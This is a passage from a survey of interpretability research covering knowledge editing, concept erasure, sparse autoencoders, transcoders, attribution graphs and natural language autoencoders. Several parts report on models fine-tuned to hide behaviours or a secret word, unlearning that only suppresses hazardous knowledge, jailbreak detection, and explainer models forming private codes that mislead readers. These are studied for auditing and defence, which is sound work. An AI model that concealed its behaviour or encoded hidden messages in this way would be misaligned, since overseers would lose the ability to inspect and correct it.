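Meng and colleagues had used average tracing results to choose which layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this works for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time. A layer's *tracing effect* was the share of the right answer's lost probability that this recovered, at whichever token gave the best result. They then used ROME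 to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. Their score for an edit was the share of the possible gain in the false answer's probability:

edit success = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The two should rise together if edits work best where the model stores the fact. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still succeeded. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

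Hase and colleagues then tried to bring the two tasks closer together. They erased the true answer, strengthened it, or replaced it with whatever the model had answered under noise. In the version most like tracing, called Fact Forcing, they edited the model to give the true answer even when the subject was noisy. They tested each version with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The clearest relationship was for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, at about 3%, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

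They concluded that tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the model's answer. Since information builds up over many layers, an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. They still credited tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME does work better there on average. But if tracing and editing show different things, a successful edit doesn't confirm a claim about where the model stores something, although many studies had used edits for this purpose.

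### Possible replies

The 94.7% may largely reflect the last layer's failure, since ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, leaving little variation to explain. This weakens the main regression but not the whole result. Across all the tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much for tracing to explain.

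The tracing method might also be flawed. Zhang and Nanda found that noise exaggerates the peak in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by setting activations to zero, but neither noise nor zeroing involves swapping in a similar subject, which Zhang and Nanda recommend. Another possible explanation is Meng's conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. The exact layer then wouldn't matter within the middle range, but the conjecture doesn't explain why edits also work at layer 1 or layer 25.

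Localisation may affect how robust an edit is. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared ways of choosing which components to train. Edits confined to the components that look up facts held up better when the question took another form, and were harder to undo. The researchers identified these components by their role in an intermediate step. Methods that chose components only by their effects on the output did worse. Some kinds of localisation therefore seem to make edits more robust, but this is not evidence for choosing a layer by causal tracing.

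Recent papers take different views. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, runs ROME at a software toolkit's default layer and skips tracing. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, still describes editing as possible because facts are localised in MLPs. *CounterMoral*'s practice fits the evidence from Hase and colleagues better, since a good default layer is useful even if tracing an individual fact isn't.

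### What edits break

Suppose an edit makes a model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. The model should give the same answer when the question is paraphrased, and it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. Meng and colleagues found that earlier methods tended to fail one of these tests, while ROME did well on both. The second test is hard because the keys overlap.

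The new fact also implies others. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France, and a visitor would pay in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested such implications with 5,000 edits and found that the leading methods did not change them consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. ROME's inconsistency is unsurprising because the optimisation that chooses v rewards the answer "Paris" but not "France".

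Even the basic success rates were inflated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits on ordinary question answering and found an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier evaluations. The main cause was teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while grading each word. If the new answer is "New York City" and the edited model would write "New Jersey", the tester still supplies "New York", and the model gets credit for adding "City". The tester also stops the answer at the correct length, so the model isn't penalised for continuing with something false.

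Repeated edits do more damage. In the same study, the methods failed drastically after only 1,000 successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT first make a model gradually lose earlier edits and general ability, then cause a sudden collapse. Each update protects the old keys only on average, so small errors can accumulate.

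### Erasing concepts and splitting weights into parts

*Concept erasure* tries to remove everything a model represents about a subject, rather than one fact. In its simplest form, a researcher picks a direction u of length 1 that stands for the concept and stops a matrix from writing along it:

W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W

Erasing the direction u = (1, 0) turns an output of (3, 4) into (0, 4). It also removes the first entry of an unrelated concept in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so erasure harms any concept whose direction overlaps with u. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept once the average activation is the same whether or not the concept is present, and derives the smallest change that achieves this. However, later layers are not linear and may still detect the concept.

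Barez and colleagues use PISCES as their example of concept erasure. This method splits the output vectors of MLP neurons into more readable features, picks out the features tied to the concept, and subtracts them from the weights. In the 2025 paper's tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, PISCES lowered accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7% and harmed other knowledge less than rival methods did.

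*Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights themselves and splits them into parts that a researcher could remove separately. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and learns to predict which pieces matter for each input. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights and as few of them as possible to matter at once. It also switches the supposedly unimportant pieces off by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. This last requirement builds an ablation test into the method.

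The researchers recovered the expected parts in small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One matrix has many such decompositions, and the criteria have to select among them. For instance, a 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of one piece along each axis, and also the sum of one piece along each diagonal.

### Neurons as built-in steering vectors

A model's weights are already divided into simple parts. Each MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector, its column of W, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they looked mainly at what makes neurons fire.

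One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they mostly kept their meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also argue for neurons as units of explanation. Arora's group found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

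Facts nevertheless involve many neurons. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, removing a fact required intervening on 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. After the researchers intervened on the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. The remaining neurons still represented a famous Latin American writer. This fits the finding that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and suggests that the idea of each fact being stored in a single place is too simple.

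The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons' output vectors for steering. These vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods, although they needed no training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

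They also helped an AI auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. 新智元 reports that the auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, identified 40% of these behaviours from outputs alone and 61% when it could also steer along the main directions of the fine-tuning change. Adding neuron readings raised this to 75%. The tests ran the auditor three times on each of 58 models with a hidden behaviour, and Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers.

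### Unlearning that hides knowledge

*Unlearning* methods train a model to forget dangerous material, and developers usually judge them by whether the model now fails questions about it. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. On the standard test, where the model picks a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

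Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Some act like a backdoor, in that text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's computation but text about other subjects doesn't. Others let the model compute the answer and then suppress it in the last layers. Either mechanism may make a model safer to use without deleting the knowledge. Ranking the right answer first among four is easier than producing it unaided, so the test doesn't show that every such model could still use the knowledge in practice.

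Similarly, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

If editing certain weights makes a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, those weights can control the answer. Showing that they stored the original fact would at least require evidence that the same edit works less well elsewhere in the model, and Hase and colleagues found that it usually doesn't. High success rates also aren't unique to specialised editing methods such as ROME. On a standard set of questions, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%.

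*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of an update can reveal which layer someone edited. That layer is where the editor wrote the new fact, which may not be where the model stored the old one.

An edit is even weaker evidence of how the model represents a fact. Gradient descent optimised the vector v to produce "Paris", so v may have little in common with what the model computes for the Eiffel Tower, which really is there. It would be better evidence that the model stores the new location as it does other facts if it also answered "France" when asked for the edited subject's country and "euros" when asked for the local currency.

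A failed attempt to delete information from a model can be more informative than a successful one. When a model stops giving an answer, the information may be gone or only suppressed. But if the model still ranks the right answer first far more often than chance across many questions, some of the information must have survived somewhere in the model.

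## Replacing parts of a model with more readable ones

Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, as Llama's "John" neuron does, so a circuit of neurons is hard to read. Researchers have therefore trained small networks that imitate parts of a model, or rewrite its activations, using units that each respond to something recognisable. They can then study and change these units instead of the original neurons. However, an imitation may produce the right output through a different computation from the model's, so an explanation of how the imitation works can be wrong about the model.

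### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) attributes such neurons partly to *superposition*, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts. The network can give the concepts the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, it takes the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts are weaker but still detectable. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few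 of the concepts occur together.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + b′

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and b′ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

while holding each column of D at length 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most features to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of D is the direction in which one feature writes. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find, so researchers have to name the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

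A language model can also name the features. It proposes a description of a feature and then estimates how active the feature will be on other texts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, warn that the average score for these estimates over all features can be misleading. An SAE could use most of its features for two-word phrases, which are easy to describe, and reconstruct everything else with a few unreadable features that are active on a large share of the text. They recommend also calculating an average that weights each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

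### Clamping a feature

To *clamp* a feature is to hold it at a chosen value c. If dᵢ is the feature's column of D, the new activation is

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

If the feature has a value of 2 and the researcher wants 10, clamping adds 8dᵢ. Clamping is a form of conditional steering because the amount added depends on how active the feature already is. The formula starts from h rather than ĥ, so it keeps the part of h that the SAE did not reconstruct.

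The best-known example dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. One feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a clamped version, which mentioned the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects.

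This showed that a method without labels could find a direction with a recognisable effect in a large commercial model. It is weaker evidence about how Claude normally represents the bridge, because ten times the normal maximum is far outside the range that later layers usually receive, and a steering vector that nobody claims is a unit of the model might have had a similar effect. A later section covers SAEBench and AxBench, two benchmarks that compare SAEs with other methods.

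### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. A *transcoder* instead reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its features can take the place of the MLP's neurons. Ameisen's group used *cross-layer transcoders* (CLTs), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x₍ₗ₎ is the stream that layer l reads, the features and the predicted MLP output are

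a₍ₗ₎ = JumpReLU(E₍ₗ₎x₍ₗ₎)

ŷ₍ₗ₎ = D₍₁ₗ₎a₍₁₎ + D₍₂ₗ₎a₍₂₎ + … + D₍ₗₗ₎a₍ₗ₎

where D₍₁ₗ₎ is the matrix through which layer 1's features write to layer l. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. For each feature i, the penalty is

λ tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖aᵢ)

where Dᵢ collects everything the feature writes. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Letting one feature write to many layers makes the resulting circuits much simpler, since the transcoder doesn't need a fresh copy of the feature at each layer.

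Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a CLT produces a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original in 50% of test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. Part of the difficulty is that errors build up, because each layer of the replacement receives a slightly wrong stream, unlike the ones the CLT was trained on.

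A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. Ameisen's group therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They compute the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction, and add it back as an *error term*. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. But as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input.

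### Computing and checking an attribution graph

Freezing makes the influence of one feature on another linear, and researchers can draw it as an *attribution graph*. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A₍ₛₜ₎ = a₍ₛ₎w₍ₛₜ₎

where a₍ₛ₎ is the source's activation and w₍ₛₜ₎ adds up every linear route from s to t, including routes through the frozen attention heads. A backward pass that treats the frozen parts as constants gives all the weights into a node at once. For example, a feature might receive 2.0 from an earlier feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 0.4 from a token and 0.6 from an error term. Its total input is 3.0, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold.

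Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen's group suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the method freezes the attention patterns. For the same reason, the method shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved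 it.

The error terms guarantee that the output matches the original model's, so this match is no evidence for a graph. The evidence has to come from interventions in the original model. Researchers add or subtract a feature's direction, then compare the resulting changes in later features and in the output with the changes expected from the graph. If the acronym graph is right, suppressing the features for "Digital" should weaken the features that promote "DAG". Ameisen's group report that the changes in such tests were generally in the direction expected from their graphs, with some deviations. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

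### How much the graphs leave unexplained

An error term is an unexplained part of the computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores for how much a graph relies on error terms. *Completeness* is the share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. The feature with an input of 3.0 would score (2.0 + 0.4)/3.0 = 0.8. The *replacement score* is the share of the tokens' influence on the output that travels along paths with no error terms.

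The best of four designs in that paper scored 0.90 on completeness but only 0.62 on replacement, partly because small errors compound along a path. If each of five steps is 90% free of error, the path is only 0.9⁵ = 59% free of it. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports about 0.95 on completeness and 0.8 on replacement for both GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. These replacement scores mean that between 20% and 38% of the influence in the graphs passes through something unexplained, even before pruning.

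Circuits made of SAE features have the same weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work in which the circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21. Removing the residual stream's error terms, the part of the activations that the features don't capture, severely disrupted the model.

A high score wouldn't prove that the graph has the right steps either. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* shows why with a toy network whose computation was known. Suppose layer 1 computes x from the input and layer 2 computes y from x. One CLT feature at layer 1 can write x to the first layer's output and y to the second's. This takes one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The graph then shows y coming directly from the input. Changing x in the original model would also change y, which would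 expose the mistake. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Whether features are the model's own units

If features were the units a model computes with, SAEs of different sizes should find mostly the same ones. In 2025, Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model. Lin and Liu (2026) recount in *Position* that about a third of the larger SAE's features were absent from the smaller one. Leask's group also trained *meta-SAEs*, which decompose the features of another SAE, and found that many of the larger SAE's features were combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

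The missing third is not very damaging on its own, since a larger dictionary should contain features that a smaller one lacks. The decomposition is more serious, because if "Einstein" is one unit at one dictionary size and a combination of three at another, the choice of size determines what counts as a unit. Lin and Liu go further and suggest that the decomposition may be arbitrary, which would make it unjustified to attribute behaviour to individual features. The results don't establish this, because two-thirds of the features did have counterparts.

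Training the same design twice from different random starting points is a stricter test. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for transcoders of several sizes. They separated out *neuron features*, which read and write in almost the same directions as a single MLP neuron. Their counts imply that nearly all neuron features reappeared in a second run and very few others did:

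| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features with a close match in another run | Other features with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

In 13 public transcoders, neuron features were a small part of the dictionary but typically accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers. The other features did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, and their weights had moved less from their random starting values. These findings support the case that Shone and Dunlap and Arora's group made for neurons.

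Ameisen's group found that neurons worked less well than transcoders in replacement models. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result on a Gemma model, then partly reversed it by keeping only the most active neurons and training one linear map to correct their combined output. This version changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore has little effect on behaviour. Transcoders still had features for specific two-word phrases in 76% of the cases tested, compared with almost none for neurons, and some transcoders gave higher replacement scores.

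Because of this instability, finding a feature once is poor evidence that the model uses it as a unit, though the feature may still be meaningful, since two runs may divide the same activations in different but equally useful ways. Good reconstruction isn't much better evidence that the model uses a feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and three out of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. Later sections cover similar tests, including tests of SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

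### Google DeepMind's negative results and the replies

Features might be useful even if they aren't the model's own units. In 2025, Smith and colleagues reported testing this on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised by *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a detector that used a few SAE features to work well on the new prompts, because it would be less able to learn irrelevant patterns.

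Instead, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation, did better than the SAE features on the new data. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

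In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple methods could match SAEs on a range of such tasks. Smith's group gave SAE research a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described the team's broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Some replies to this criticism come from the critics themselves. Harmful intent may be a fuzzy idea that no small set of concepts captures. If so, even a perfect SAE would do worse than a probe on this task. Smith's group also became unsure whether to expect a perfect SAE to beat a probe. And a probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already has in mind, whereas an SAE can find things nobody was looking for. The team learned from one SAE feature that only the harmless prompts in the training data contained questions, so a detector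 could have told the prompts apart by looking for question marks. They cleaned the data before training the probes, which helped the probes as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in other datasets without using SAEs.

Another reply is that the flaws may be fixable. Smith's group point to a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, that appears to reduce some of them, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concedes that future SAEs may be useful even if current ones are not. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls SAEs a valuable tool. These are good reasons to keep using SAEs to explore a model and generate hypotheses, but not to think that the features are the units the model computes with.

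### Describing activations in sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of features with ordinary English. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token's usual vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads the text and tries to reproduce the activation. If V(h) is the text and R is the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

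‖h − R(V(h))‖²

over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a more accurate reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Without preparation the verbaliser produces nonsense, so both models first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers asked to guess what a model would be thinking at the end of a passage. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting from readable text. Reconstruction typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance after the preparatory stage and 60 to 80% at the end of training.

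The researchers tested the explanations in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user trait that the context implied. Scores improved during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

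Many of the claims were nonetheless false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about other details were. For a text about Korean history, an explanation might cite a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and they advise readers to look for themes rather than rely on single statements. NLAs also require a lot of compute, about 500 generated tokens per activation.

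### Steering with edited explanations

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can edit an explanation and use the result to steer. The steering direction is the difference between two reconstructions:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

Fraser-Taliente's group tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words too, and added a multiple of Δ to the activation at that token. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction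 had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a layer where earlier work had located the plan.

This experiment can't rule out that Δ simply promotes the word "mouse". A second experiment addresses this better. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. They then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit named no particular number, so it seems to have changed something the model used in choosing its answer. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a weaker control than a vector built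 from a different edited explanation.

### Why reconstruction can't certify an explanation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct activations well from false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training one NLA for a small Qwen model in the usual way and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Even in the first, reinforcement learning lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. An NLA trained only on the last paragraphs of explanations still explained 67% of the variance, so much of the information may come from that paragraph, which usually quotes the final token correctly.

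*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from an explanation. If an NLA's explanations are true, one can swap "cat" and "dog" wherever they occur and have the reconstructor swap them back before it starts. Every reconstruction is as good as before, but the explanations now mislead readers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the related point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

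Denamganaï also measured the problem by having a language model rank a true account of a conversation against several fluent accounts with one or two false details. A score of 0% is no better than ranking with shuffled evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The language model scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself, but 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model when it read the NLA's explanations. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. They also never mentioned a hint in the prompt that had caused some of the model's answers, although a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation.

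*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed single claims in a released NLA's explanations and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. In small artificial set-ups, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente's group had found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, so they may not arise in every NLA, but the training objective does nothing to prevent them.

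*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Using NLAs to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its original revealed the word in most cases. NLAs seem best suited to tasks like this, where a suggested answer is easy to check. A later section covers their use in auditing production models.

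### Models designed with readable parts

All of these methods produce a separate description of a trained model, so researchers have to show that the description matches the model. The alternative is to train a model whose parts are readable, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design.

A *concept bottleneck* model first scores a fixed list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier, for example, might score wing colour and beak shape before it names the species. If a person corrects a wrong score, the answer changes accordingly. The explanation of how the scores produce the answer is correct by construction, but nothing guarantees the explanation of how the network produces the scores. A score can also carry more information than its label suggests, for example if the network learns to use 0.73 and 0.74 to signal different species.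 The fixed list also limits the model's capability, because anything missing from it cannot help the model. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, describes such models, including versions for language, as usually limited to simple matching within one domain.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For a model of a given size, sparser weights meant worse predictions, and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. There are no error terms, because the readable network itself produces the output. The models have no list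 of concepts, and what each neuron stands for is still a hypothesis that researchers have to test by ablation, as in any other model.

An *attention-sparse* transformer limits how many earlier tokens each head draws on. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye et al., 2025) gave existing models extra training that removed more than 99% of their attention connections with little or no worsening of their predictions. The circuits found in these models had far fewer connections. Making attention sparse reduces capability much less than making the weights sparse, but it leaves the MLPs as hard to read as before. The remaining attention connections show which tokens exchange information, but not what the information is.

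Dingeto proposes retraining a model so that linear probes can always read chosen content from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, this worked well for 64 chosen words without measurably worsening the model's text predictions. With 512 words, predictions were clearly worse, by 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit). The method doesn't guarantee that the model uses the readable content to produce its answers. Training on interchange interventions, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, aims to make the model use it, but requires someone to write down the algorithm beforehand.

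Yang's own proposal combines neural networks with explicit symbols. While computing an answer, a model should pass through several checkpoints whose meanings people can read and whose values they can change, and each change should affect everything after it. In a customer-service system, for instance, the refund amount could be a checkpoint that a reviewer inspects before the company pays. An existing example is NLProlog, which writes out the steps of a proof as symbols but uses opaque text embeddings to judge whether two phrases match.

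Yang leaves the rest of the network opaque to preserve its capacity. A space with d dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, but only d that are exactly perpendicular. Giving every direction a single meaning would therefore drastically reduce the number of concepts a model could hold. Adding only a few readable checkpoints avoids most of this loss.

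The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody knows how much capability a general model would lose. Yang acknowledges that most existing systems of this kind are small and confined to one task, and that Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge as symbols, shows how hard it is to cover everything. Changing the refund amount is guaranteed to change the later steps that depend on it, but the network might also pass information to those steps by another route. A designer would have to block every such route before the checkpoints could fully explain the decision.

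## Mathematical limits on finding a single correct explanation

Suppose a shop sells to 60 customers a day, and a statistician models this as the number of visitors times the share who buy something. The data fit 100 visitors with a 60% share and 200 visitors with a 30% share equally well. Another ten years of sales records wouldn't help, because both versions predict the same sales. The two quantities are not *identifiable* from sales alone, but they become identifiable if someone also counts the visitors.

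Méloux and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They say two explanations of the same behaviour under the same standards conflict if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Researchers seldom state that they expect a single explanation, but phrases such as "discover the circuit" imply that there is only one.

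### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a program could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They searched in both directions, from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to locations, and uniqueness failed in all four ways that they tested:

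| Question | What they searched | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | Every part of the network, run with the rest deleted | 85 circuits, all without errors |
| What does a given circuit compute inside? | Every way of reading its neurons as logic gates | About 536 readings per circuit, 45,543 in all |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Two candidate algorithms | Both, with perfect interchange accuracy |
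| Where is a given algorithm? | Every group of neurons | 159 mappings for the two algorithms together |

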